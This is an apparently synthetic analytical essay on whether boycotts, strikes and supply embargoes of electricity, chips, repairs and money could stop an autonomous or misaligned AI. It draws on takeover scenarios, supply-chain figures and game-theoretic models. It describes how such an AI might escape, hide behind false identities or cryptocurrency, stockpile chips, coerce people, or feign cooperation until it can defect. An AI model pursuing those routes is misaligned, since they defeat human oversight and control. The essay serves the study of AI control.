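# Economic boycotts and refusal to work with an AI as a means of stopping it

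## What it would mean to boycott an AI

An economic boycott of an AI is an attempt to stop or restrain it by withholding what people supply to it, such as electricity, computer chips, repairs, labour or money. Most proposals for keeping control of AI systems that come to outperform people concern how to design such systems or who should be allowed to build them. A boycott would come later, when a dangerous system is already running and people want it to stop. Computers need power and maintenance, which people currently provide, so a whole economy might be able to stop an AI by refusing to serve it. The main doubt is that AI may enter the economy gradually, and people who have come to rely on a system will find it hard to give up.

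Refusal is the general word for withholding goods, services, labour, custom or money from an AI or from those who run it. A strike is a collective refusal to work. A boycott is an organised, voluntary refusal to buy from or deal with a target. An embargo is a ban on trade with a target, often in particular goods such as oil, and is usually declared by a government. Sanctions are refusals to deal that governments impose by law, including embargoes and milder measures. Someone who abandons a boycott risks only social disapproval, while a firm that breaks sanctions may be taken to court.

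The word "boycott" comes from Captain Charles Boycott, a land agent in County Mayo, Ireland, who tried to evict eleven tenants in 1880. His labourers soon left the fields, local businesses refused to trade with him, the postman would not deliver his letters, and he could hire nobody to bring in the harvest. The campaign was partly a strike and partly a boycott in the narrow sense, and any serious refusal to deal with an AI would probably combine the two as well.

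### Three targets

Someone who proposes to "boycott AI" may mean boycotting a company that makes it. Customers cancel subscriptions, engineers turn down jobs, and investors sell their shares to make the company change a policy, such as by dropping a contract or delaying a release. All the pressure works through human managers, who can count lost revenue and feel embarrassment. Much current writing about refusing AI concerns this kind of boycott. Tech Policy Press' *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* urges readers not to take part in the hype around a technology that, in the essay's view, consumes vast amounts of minerals, energy, water, computing power and human guidance and still works poorly. The essay is about an industry whose leaders still control their machines.

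When a particular system is doing harm and its owner can still shut it down, people who refuse to deal with it try to make running it cost the owner more than stopping it. They don't need to cut off the system's own resources. But the owner may have less control than it seems. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody there wants to risk their job by going against it. The owner could still shut such a system down but has strong commercial reasons not to, so a boycott would have to hurt the business more than the advice helps it.

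An autonomous AI is a system that pursues its own goals and that its developer or owner no longer reliably directs. It need not be hostile, and may only be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. People boycotting such an AI have no manager to pressure and no owner who can shut it down for them, so they aim to cut off its resources until it can no longer run or grow. Or they may aim only to make that outcome likely enough that the AI changes its conduct to avoid it.

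How the AI became autonomous also matters. Besides escape, Sotala considers people who release an AI on purpose, whether for profit or under competitive pressure, for criminal or terrorist ends, on ethical grounds, out of confidence that it is safe, or in desperation, as when someone is close to death. An AI that its owners released for profit starts with known suppliers and customers, and a boycott would have to turn them against a business partner. An escaped AI might rent servers under a false name, and its suppliers would then not know they were dealing with an AI they could refuse.

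A single act can serve any of these aims. A power company that disconnects a data centre may be punishing a developer, pressuring an owner to act or depriving an autonomous AI of power, and it may not be sure which. Success is hardest to achieve against an autonomous AI, because only in that case does it depend entirely on the physical and economic effects of the refusal.

### Sudden takeover and gradual integration

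Whether people could cut off an AI's resources depends on how it gains power. Sotala describes two scenarios. In the "classic takeover", an AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, improves itself very quickly, escapes to the internet, secretly gathers resources and then strikes. In the "gradual takeover", corporations, governments and individuals hand over one economic or administrative function after another to AI systems, which begin as narrow tools and become general through upgrades, until they make all the decisions. People know that this is risky, but by then much of society is built around the systems, which are profitable and good at giving people what they like. This second scenario is one of gradual integration, with no single moment of takeover.

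Refusing to deal with an AI would do very little to stop the classic takeover, because people can't boycott an AI they don't know about, and this one stays hidden until it can take what it needs without asking. People would also have no time to organise. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. It defines a "hard takeoff" as an AGI taking effective control of the world within a few years or less. An earlier definition set the limit at months, but Sotala and Yampolskiy extended it because even a few years might be too short for society to react properly.

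An AI that must trade to keep running is far more vulnerable to a boycott. It has to buy electricity, rent or buy computers, pay for repairs and find customers, and each of these depends on someone who could refuse. Because these dealings recur, people can watch how the AI behaves, withhold some cooperation, and withhold more if its behaviour gets worse. A "soft takeoff", in which AIs surpass people slowly enough for people to keep intervening, gives them time to do this.

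The same slow process also makes a boycott harder because people become more dependent on the AI with each task they hand over, and so would suffer more if they stopped using it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that the spread of AI labour would weaken boycotts and strikes in general. The process may also not stay slow. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagine a takeoff that seems soft for ten years, until a breakthrough in hardware turns it into a hard one. They also note that halving the human share of the work of developing AI can at most double the speed of that work, but cutting the share from half to one per cent speeds it up many times over. A slow decade would therefore be poor evidence that people still had years to organise.

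### Law and exchange

The idea that trade might restrain a powerful AI is not new, and it has mostly been an argument about law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) asks the reader to imagine choosing a new country to live in. A sensible migrant would ask whether the inhabitants offered good opportunities for trade and whether the law kept theft and violence down, rather than look for a nation of short and sickly people or pick one by its answers to a survey of values. Hanson wants people to judge future robots in the same way. He argues that if robots get what they want mainly through voluntary exchange, people need not care much what the robots want.

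Hanson argues that while robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them as able and law-abiding partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, he expects people to be like retired migrants, with few skills to sell, and to live on what they own. Their safety will then depend on robots respecting property, which he thinks is more secure if robots use the same law to keep peace among themselves. In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he again proposed law as the most promising way to soften conflict between people and superintelligent machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a similar view from J. S. Hall, a writer on machine ethics, who wanted dealings between people and machines to be economic and to follow "universal rules of property and reciprocity".

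In a boycott, many traders together refuse to trade. Hanson's 2009 post does not mention boycotts, but his two stages show when one could be effective. Early on, people have skills and goods whose loss would set an AI back, but in the retirement stage they have hardly anything to withhold. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) states that if machines could sustain and expand an economy without humans, humanity "would lose its trade leverage" over them. Such machines would amount to a self-sufficient AI, one that can maintain and expand itself without human labour or consent.

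Sotala and Yampolskiy were sceptical of the whole approach, and several of their objections also apply to boycotts. Defenders of trade sometimes appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain by trading even if one of them is better at everything. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer with the history of horses in Britain. The number of horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. Every horse could have kept a job at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. If human work became worth that little to an AI, a strike would harm the AI equally little. Sotala and Yampolskiy also point out that an AI might get rid of its human trading partners and replace them with better ones. Hall himself saw part of this problem. He thought a lone AI would do best to specialise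 and trade, but a community of AIs could trade with one another, improve rapidly and leave people behind.

Their objection about enforcement bears most directly on a boycott. Some AIs may never adopt cooperative values, so a society that includes them needs enforcement strong enough to keep them in line. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that humans could not provide this alone or with the help of narrow AI, because AIs would eventually hold great power even in a soft takeoff. Enforcement would require AGIs that reliably share human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy infer that researchers do better to work on building safe AGIs in the first place, since a good enough design might help even in a hard takeoff. A boycott is enforcement by humans alone, so if they are right, it cannot be a permanent safeguard. But their argument is about where a soft takeoff ends up, and it does not rule out human refusal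 to work in the earlier years.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post written in response to Hanson, suggests that AIs that cared nothing for people might still uphold a law that protected them. A powerful AI facing one person gains by theft whenever the person's property, less the cost of taking it, is worth more than anything the person would produce with it. But in a large group where no member is stronger than all the rest combined, everyone can commit in advance to defend whoever is attacked. A faction that wants to rob a minority then faces two deterrents that don't rely on kindness. It must recruit a majority without anybody reporting it, and its members must worry that they could be the next victims.

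This argument is an analogy with human societies, and the post concedes that compassion and conformity may also play a part there. It also warns that any obvious dividing line is dangerous, because it lets each party guess which side the others will take. A boycott of all AIs would draw such a line between humans and machines. But other AIs might have their own reasons to join a boycott of one AI that had broken the rules, which would make that boycott stronger and safer for the people who started it.

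Writers have since revived the proposal. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that AIs should have basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. These rights would allow many small, repeated trades that give both sides more to lose from conflict, though Salib and Goldstein say the rights are "not a panacea". *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a social contract that gives both humans and AIs rights and obligations, and warns that an AI threatened with deletion would pretend to cooperate until it was strong enough to defect. That warning also applies to threats to stop working with an AI, at least if the AI expects this to destroy it.

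A full-length case for boycotting an autonomous AI is hard to find. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) comes closest, using formal models to examine when a misaligned AI would trade with people and when it would steal from them. The penalties Thompson considers include caps on electricity and computing power. In his bleakest scenario, people threaten to produce only enough to live on, which leaves the AI little to steal. But Thompson wants to show how people could survive alongside such an AI on tolerable terms, and he does not explain how an economy would shut one down.

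### Five conditions

Refusal could stop an autonomous AI only if five things were true at once. The first is that the AI needs something people provide. An input is anything an AI needs to keep running or grow, and people have leverage to the extent that they can harm the AI's aims by withholding inputs it cannot replace. Captain Boycott had crops in the ground and could not harvest them by himself. An AI with its own power plant and repair robots would be much less vulnerable than he was.

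The threat of losing the input must also be credible, meaning that the party making it would find it worth carrying out when the time came. Suppose a hospital relies on an AI to run its wards and threatens to disconnect it. If disconnection would kill patients, the AI has good reason to expect the hospital to back down. Refusers who mean to stop an AI by cutting off its inputs, without bargaining, still face the same problem, because they have to go through with the refusal.

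A boycott of an AI works only if enough people take part. The smallest number that suffices, called the participation threshold, depends heavily on who they are, since one large chipmaker may matter more than a million customers. The persistent difficulty is free riding, which means benefiting from a collective effort without contributing to it. A boycott that removes a dangerous AI protects everyone, including suppliers who kept selling to it. Each supplier can therefore reason that the boycott will succeed or fail without him, so he may as well keep the income.

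Somebody also has to enforce the boycott. As more suppliers join, an AI with money can offer more to those who remain, so the temptation to break the boycott grows. A voluntary movement can do little to those who break it except shame them. Governments can fine and prosecute, but only within their own borders, and a data centre can be built in any country willing to power it.

The last condition is that the boycott must start early enough. An AI needs people most at the beginning, when it has done little harm and few people see a reason to refuse it anything. By the time the reason is plain to everyone, the AI may have stockpiled chips, found other suppliers or become too useful to disconnect.

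## What an AI needs from people and who could withhold it

The leverage people gain by withholding an input from an AI depends on how soon the loss would hurt the AI, how many suppliers would have to refuse, and what the AI could use instead.

### Flows and stocks

An AI uses up some inputs, such as electricity, as they arrive. Cutting these off can stop it, and a chip that loses power stops at once. Other inputs, such as chips, last. An AI that can't buy new chips can keep running the ones it has, so cutting off the supply limits its growth at first and then slowly shrinks it as the old chips wear out.

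A chip embargo would shrink an AI's stock of working chips slowly. If an AI starts the year with S working chips, a fraction d of them fail and n new ones arrive, it ends the year with S × (1 − d) + n chips. A complete embargo sets n to zero. If one chip in ten then fails each year (an assumed rate, for illustration), an AI that starts with 100,000 chips still has about 59,000 after five years and 35,000 after ten.

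Better software could make up for the losses. At that failure rate, an AI that got just over 11 per cent more work out of each chip every year could keep doing the same total amount of work. Ajeya Cotra suggests in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that AIs left to themselves might begin by condensing their models so that more copies fit on the same hardware, though she thinks they would eventually run out of such savings. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that restricting chips limits AI less and less. During the Cold War, restricting chips restricted computing because hardware determined almost all computing power.

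The number of suppliers that must refuse in order to stop an AI depends on whether others can replace them. Chipmaking is a chain of steps, and if the only maker of a necessary machine refuses, no company later in the chain can make up for it. Cloud companies, which rent out computers, compete to sell much the same service. If one drops an AI as a customer, another can accept it, so nearly all of them have to refuse.

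| Input | Who supplies it | How many would have to refuse | How soon the AI would suffer | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Local utilities and grid operators | Often one per site, but every site counts | Minutes to days, depending on backup power | Gas turbines, or solar panels with batteries |
| Data-centre space | Cloud companies, and AI developers with their own sites | Nearly all, since they are substitutes | At once on that site | Another host or privately owned machines |
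| Chipmaking machines | ASML, for the most advanced kind | One | Years for new machines, sooner for servicing | Older machines |
| Advanced chips | Mainly TSMC | One, for most of the supply | Months to years | Installed chips, better software, smaller chipmakers |
| Repairs and spare parts | Technicians and equipment makers | The staff of each site | Hours for a large training run, far longer for a finished model | Spare machines, new staff, robots |
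| Human labour | Perhaps tens of millions of people | Few in specialist jobs, very many elsewhere | Days to years | Other workers, robots |
| Money and customers | Businesses and consumers | Millions | Months | Savings, other customers, fraud |
| Fresh data | Writers, websites, paid raters | Millions | Years, and only for growth | Old data, machine-made data |
| Legal standing | Banks, company registries, courts | All that the AI could turn to | At once for a frozen account | Human go-betweens, shell companies, cryptocurrency |

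### Electricity and data-centre space

Cutting off the electricity is the quickest way to stop a machine. A data centre usually gets its power through one local utility, so a single company could disconnect it. Batteries typically carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators often have enough fuel for a day or two. After that the site needs fuel deliveries, which people could also refuse to make. Some AI data centres have their own gas turbines, and the gas supplier could cut those off.

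A utility can disconnect a building, but an AI is software that can run in many buildings at once. The utility can't see what its customers' computers are doing, so somebody has to find the copies first. A site that houses a copy may also hold hospital records or run a bank's payments, and disconnecting it could disrupt those too.

Cloud companies are better placed, because they know which accounts rent which machines and can close an account in minutes. The business is also fairly concentrated. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites Synergy Research Group figures that give Amazon 26 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Those shares cover all rented computing, of which AI services make up about a third.

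The three together have 61 per cent of the market, so an AI that they all turned away could still look for a host among the providers that share the other 39 per cent. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives Oracle 4 per cent and CoreWeave, which specialises in AI, 2 per cent. It also lists two AI developers, SpaceX with 3 per cent and Anthropic with 2 per cent. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that both had just entered the ten largest providers for the first time. If a developer lost control of a model running in its own data centres, a refusal by the other cloud companies might not affect the model at all.

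### Chips and the machines that make them

Far fewer firms make the best chips than rent them out. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML also services the machines it has sold, so withdrawing its engineers and spare parts could hurt existing factories much sooner than refusing to sell new machines.

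The most important user of those machines is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs, including those of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts Samsung second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent. These figures include the cheap chips in televisions and laptops, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chips. Estimates usually put its share of the most advanced processors at about 90 per cent.

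An AI that lost TSMC as a supplier would struggle to replace it. Samsung and SMIC together sell less than a sixth as much, and demand for AI servers already helps to keep TSMC's advanced production lines full. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, recalling that cloud companies told him they had started work on their electricity supply five or six years earlier, and that the bottleneck was silicon from TSMC. Governments already use this concentration when they restrict exports of advanced chips, though smugglers evade the rules.

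How much an embargo would achieve depends on how long the installed chips last. Large cloud companies have generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, which some critics think is too long. El Louadi (2025), who is sceptical that superintelligence is near, calls AI hardware "rapidly depreciating". Rental prices suggest slower depreciation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites analyses which found that Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2023, was renting for more in 2026 than it had earlier because computing power was so scarce.

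The rental evidence is more relevant to a boycott. Chips lose value mostly because better ones come along, and an AI that can't buy better ones has no reason to discard its old ones. An embargo would create its own severe shortage, making old chips more valuable to whoever holds them. An AI with a large stock of chips could probably keep working for several years after its last delivery.

### Repairs and human labour

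Data centres need constant attention. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults, mostly in the hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, roughly once every three hours. A walkout by technicians could therefore stall a training run of that size within hours. Running a finished model is much less easily disrupted, because each copy needs only one machine or a small group of them, and when one copy fails the others keep running.

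A large data centre employs at most a few hundred people once it is built, so a strike at one site needs few participants, but the operator can also replace them fairly easily. Many more people work in the mines, factories, power stations and ports that keep data centres supplied. In the conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees.

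Most of the tens of millions of potential strikers don't know that they work for an AI, which limits their leverage. Lee's examples include miners and the people who climb telephone poles to replace cables. A copper miner in Chile doesn't know where his copper goes, so he can't refuse to supply a particular AI without refusing to supply everyone. Many of these people would also be replaceable. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces so that it can tell them exactly what to do. He hopes people would not put up with this, but if some did, an AI could replace an experienced striker with anyone able to follow instructions.

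### Money, data and legal standing

Customers can withhold money, which an AI could use to buy most of the other things it needs. Their refusal takes effect slowly, however, because an AI can spend its savings or find other buyers. It may have no effect at all during a shortage of computing power, when other customers are waiting to replace anyone who cancels a subscription. CNAS describes AI companies with more demand than they can serve. Anthropic, for instance, tightened the limits on how much its customers could use its Claude models at busy times.

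People can also bargain by withholding data. Developers train models on people's text, pictures and code, and pay workers to rate the models' output. By a common estimate, developers will have used up nearly all the good public text between 2026 and 2032, which would make new writing more valuable to them. In a "data strike", people would hide their posts, websites would block the programs that collect text, and raters would stop rating.

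Models get worse when text written by AI replaces human text in their training data, a problem that researchers call model collapse. Supporters of a boycott argue that developers therefore could not use AI text as a substitute for human writing. But researchers largely avoided the problem when they kept the original human text and added AI text to it. Developers can also train models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

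A data strike might win writers better pay from AI companies, which need data for their next model. It would do little to an autonomous AI that is already running, because a trained model needs no more training data to work. Current information about prices, laws and its opponents' plans would still be useful to it, but people could hardly hide most of that from an AI without also hiding it from one another.

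An AI would need legal standing to hold a bank account, sign a contract or own property itself. The law generally treats an AI as property, so it has to act through its owner, a company, a paid go-between or a false identity. Banks must check who their customers are, and a government can order every bank in its territory to freeze an account, which would stop payments from it immediately. But an AI could keep money in cryptocurrency, or spread it over many go-betweens who each know little about the others. If lawmakers gave AIs the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, an AI that used them would have more to lose, because courts could take those rights away.

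### The silicon leash

In *The Silicon Leash*, the pseudonymous blogger dnhkng argues that even a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least ten to twenty years. The AI might design a better chip, but it would still need a factory that costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. The factory would need EUV machines from ASML, which cost $180–380 million each. ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing them and relies on over 5,000 suppliers.

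The second part of the argument is that chipmaking depends on know-how that nobody has written down. Samsung uses the same ASML equipment as TSMC and has a comparable research budget, but dnhkng reports that in 2025 more than 90 per cent of the chips from TSMC's advanced 3-nanometre process worked, compared with about half of Samsung's. TSMC's engineers have learned from millions of silicon wafers which settings suit each machine and what a given pattern of defects means. On this view, an AI that seized the factories by force would lose the people who know how to run them. Lee similarly thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

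Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this know-how because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Samsung's difficulties also support a weaker conclusion than the one dnhkng draws. If half the chips on each wafer work instead of nine-tenths, the factory produces a little over half as many usable chips, and each one costs more but can still run an AI.

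The third part concerns customers. Chip factories are so expensive that they have to run nearly full. According to dnhkng, they make money above about 80 per cent of capacity and become unsustainable below 50–60 per cent. dnhkng also says the industry needs around $300 billion of spending a year, compared with revenue of $656 billion in 2024. Rich AI companies could not easily keep it going alone, because a firm that makes specialised chemicals may also depend on sales to carmakers and phone makers, and may close if those sales collapse. On these figures, a boycott by ordinary buyers could in principle damage the chip supply, but only if it wiped out more than half of the industry's sales. It would also deprive people of phones, cars and medical equipment long before any installed AI chip stopped working.

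dnhkng doesn't propose a boycott. The blog series argues for a bargain in which the AI helps to run the economy and people keep the factories going. dnhkng, in *The Game Theory of Cooperation*, estimates that an AI would get about a thousand times as much computing power by cooperating as by fighting, though the blogger simply assumes the figures behind this. The same post also concedes that the dependence is temporary. It describes an AI that wants only to make paperclips, cooperates for ten to twenty years while it needs people, and then turns to making paperclips on a vast scale. If that is right, the leash buys time but doesn't make the AI safe.

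Refusing to supply an AI is less effective against open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who already owns suitable hardware can run a copy without a cloud company or more chips. If such a model became autonomous, or if a closed model copied itself onto private machines, a refusal by chip makers and cloud companies would keep it from growing very large but would not switch it off. It would still need electricity and someone to pay for it, but a utility can't pick out one computer in a town without help. A small AI might still do serious harm by writing malicious software or deceiving people, because those activities need far less hardware than training a new model does.

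### Surviving without human maintainers

RAND, an American research organisation, found the same dependence on people in a 2025 study of whether an AI could kill everyone. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer, the scientist, lists four things the AI would have to do: aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to keep running without human support. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

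The disease scenario shows why the last requirement matters. After most people had died, the AI would still have to find isolated survivors. But by then, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the RAND study as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The AI would need human helpers or generally capable robots to act in the physical world at all.

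This supports the claim that AI needs people, but it is weaker evidence about what a boycott could do. A disease that killed almost everyone would also remove the labour of people who would never have joined a strike, so the RAND scenario is closer to a refusal with nearly total participation than to any boycott that people could organise. An AI also wouldn't have to kill the people it needs. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could order some people to act against others, and would have no reason to hurry. Cotra also thinks that AIs might take over and stay firmly in control while people still did essential physical work. People under that kind of control might not be free to refuse the work.

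Cotra's test for a self-sufficient AI is whether AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to repair power stations, buildings and computers. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips, and build new data centres and the power stations to run them. Even AIs with the skill to do all this might be unable to build the necessary robots before the grid failed if people had kept the maintenance of power stations in human hands. Cotra doubts that people would put off automating this work for long, because automation saves companies time and money.

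Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Factories already turn out thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra believes their main limitation is poor software, which AI progress could fix quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow is too expensive to use. He also points to the wheeled delivery robots he saw on a university campus six years earlier, which worked well but still aren't everywhere.

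Lee's caution about machinery seems well founded, but a boycott could become much less effective before robots can do everything. He expects robots to take over 95 to 99 per cent of the work in many jobs, with people doing the rest. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it could rely on those it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Nobody has measured how close that is. Cotra's figure of tens of millions is a guess, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs each year.

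Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes the stages in between. Today, removing all the humans from any major sector would cut its output to zero. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when it would produce more with no people in it. A total strike by the people who make and run AI would halt that work before adequacy, reduce its output between adequacy and supremacy, and increase its output after supremacy.

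### Which suppliers matter most

ASML and TSMC could each halt most of the growth in advanced computing on their own. A few of their suppliers have similar power, such as Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for EUV machines. So do the specialist engineers at these companies, because their employers could not quickly replace them. A strike by a few thousand of these engineers would slow an AI's growth more than millions of people cancelling their subscriptions.

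None of these firms could stop an AI that is already running. The companies that host it and the utilities that power it would have to do that. The three biggest cloud companies could shut it out of most of the market for rented computing, but any smaller host that took it in would also have to drop it or lose its electricity. This might require dozens of firms, still far fewer participants than a mass boycott would need. The public could help mainly by putting pressure on those firms and their governments, as opponents of new data centres already do.

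The same firms have strong reasons to keep supplying AI. TSMC sold about $40 billion worth of chips in the second quarter of 2026, helped by the AI boom, which is also making the cloud companies' revenues grow quickly. An AI that understood this could reasonably doubt that they would ever cut it off.

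## Whether the threat of refusal would change an AI's behaviour

An AI that expects its suppliers to keep selling has no reason to behave better when they threaten to stop. The economist Henry Thompson works out when such a threat would change an AI's behaviour, using a series of games between humanity and a misaligned superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants to make paperclips and can either buy the zinc it needs from people or steal it.

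### When punishing costs less than the theft

In Thompson's starting case, a government can still punish the AI. The AI moves first and either trades for zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can either do nothing or take the zinc back and punish the AI, for instance by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. Thompson uses letters for the payoffs, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

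| What happens | Payoff to the AI | Payoff to people if punishing costs 3 | Payoff to people if punishing costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | 10 | −8 | −8 |
| The AI steals and people punish it | −5 | −3 | −12 |

The AI would most like to steal and go unpunished, so its choice depends on what it expects people to do after a theft. If people lose 3 by punishing it, they will punish, because accepting the theft would mean losing 8. The AI can work this out in advance, so it trades and gets 6 instead of −5. If people lose 12 by punishing it, they do better to accept the theft, so the AI steals. A harsher penalty, such as a loss of 500 instead of 5, wouldn't deter the AI, because it knows people won't carry out the threat.

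When people punish an AI by refusing to deal with it, they lose whatever it was doing for them. A hospital that can't run its wards without the AI is in the last column of the table. If it keeps enough trained staff to manage for a few weeks, it may be in the column before, where its threat is believable even though the AI would lose no more than in the first case. Thompson also mentions bonds, which are money the AI deposits in advance and forfeits if it misbehaves. The threat to keep a bond is very credible because people gain by carrying it out.

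Thompson points out that people may sensibly tolerate some theft by an AI, much as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. An AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. Suppose people lose 2 from each theft and would lose 3 by punishing it. If they judge every case separately, they will never punish, and after ten thefts they will have lost 20. They would do better to punish the first theft if that prevented the other nine, but they would have to recognise it as the start of a series.

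### Payment in advance

Thompson then considers AIs that are too strong for any government to punish. If several such AIs control different areas, people can move some of their production from one area to another, so each AI has a reason to take less. If a single AI controls everything, people can't leave, but they will produce less once it has taken all they have. Thompson concludes that a patient AI would tax people but leave them enough to make it worth continuing to work.

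The same calculation applies to both cases. Suppose that taking everything gives the AI 10 now and 4 in every later period, while taking a moderate share gives it 7 in every period. Its choice depends on its discount factor, which is how much it values a payoff one period from now as a fraction of the same payoff today. It takes the moderate share if this factor is at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But the AI still takes whatever share suits it best, and nothing in either case makes it stop doing anything else that people object to.

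People have more to bargain with in Thompson's bleakest case, although the AI there has only one chance to take from them and no reason to care about later periods. They move first, and can produce either a large surplus or only enough to live on. The AI steals any surplus. If they produce only enough to live on, there is little to steal, and the AI can't take what they haven't made, so it must either ignore them or pay them in advance to make more.

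Paying in advance means waiting for delivery. Let E be the AI's payoff from trade, I its payoff from ignoring people, and β its discount factor over the time it has to wait. Trade is then worth β × E to the AI today, so it pays if β × E is at least I, or equivalently if β is at least I/E. With E at 6, the condition becomes harder to meet as the AI learns to manage without people:

| AI's payoff from ignoring people (I) | Lowest β at which it pays in advance | What it loses if people won't trade (E − I) |
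|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 6 | Never pays | 0 |

When I is 3, even a very impatient AI will pay, because trade doubles what it would get alone. When I is 5.9, the AI can nearly supply itself, and it pays only if it values next period's zinc at 98 per cent or more of today's. Once I reaches E, people have nothing to threaten it with.

A small doubt about whether people will deliver can have the same effect as impatience. In Thompson's model, people always keep their promise, because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. But suppose the AI sees a 5 per cent chance that they will fail to deliver, leaving it with almost nothing. Trade is then worth about 5.7 to it, even if it is perfectly patient. It would still trade if ignoring people gave it 3, but not if ignoring them gave it 5.9. An AI that is close to supplying itself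 would therefore need to trust people almost completely before it paid them.

Thompson takes the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. In Leeson's account, villagers who feared armed traders kept little worth stealing, so the traders paid in advance for goods that the villagers delivered later. The villagers' threat was realistic because carrying it out required no sacrifice. Somebody who expects to lose a harvest to thieves has no reason to grow a large one, whether or not the neighbours agree to grow less too.

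This threat gets people paid. An AI that decides not to pay ignores them and receives I, its payoff from doing so. To stop the AI altogether, people would have to reduce I to almost nothing by withholding things it can't get anywhere else. A threat that would make an AI pay a fair price for zinc might therefore be far too weak to shut it down.

### What the model leaves out

Thompson's game ends once the AI has bought the zinc, so the AI never gets a chance to take its payment back. That assumption is reasonable if the AI pays with a vaccine recipe, which people can copy and keep, but less so if it pays with machines or money that it could seize the next day. Thompson also treats humanity as one player, though millions of people and firms would each decide whether to sell.

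The game also treats the AI's payoff from ignoring people as fixed. An AI that knew people might refuse to trade with it could use some of its resources to raise that payoff, by stockpiling zinc or building machines to mine it. The less it trusted people to keep trading, the more it would gain from doing this. A threat of refusal could therefore improve an AI's behaviour in the short term but also bring forward the point at which the threat no longer works.

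Thompson's optimism depends most of all on the AI wanting what people produce. He argues that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it doesn't care about the future. But an AI that cares about the future and could make everything more cheaply itself would still have no reason to pay people or preserve them. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people as a side effect, for instance by polluting, and suggests that people might bribe it to stop. It is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing they have.

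### Comparative advantage

Thompson expects even a vastly superior AI to want human output because of comparative advantage. An AI might make zinc better than people do, but if it could spend that time on more valuable work, such as designing spacecraft, it would gain by leaving the zinc to people.

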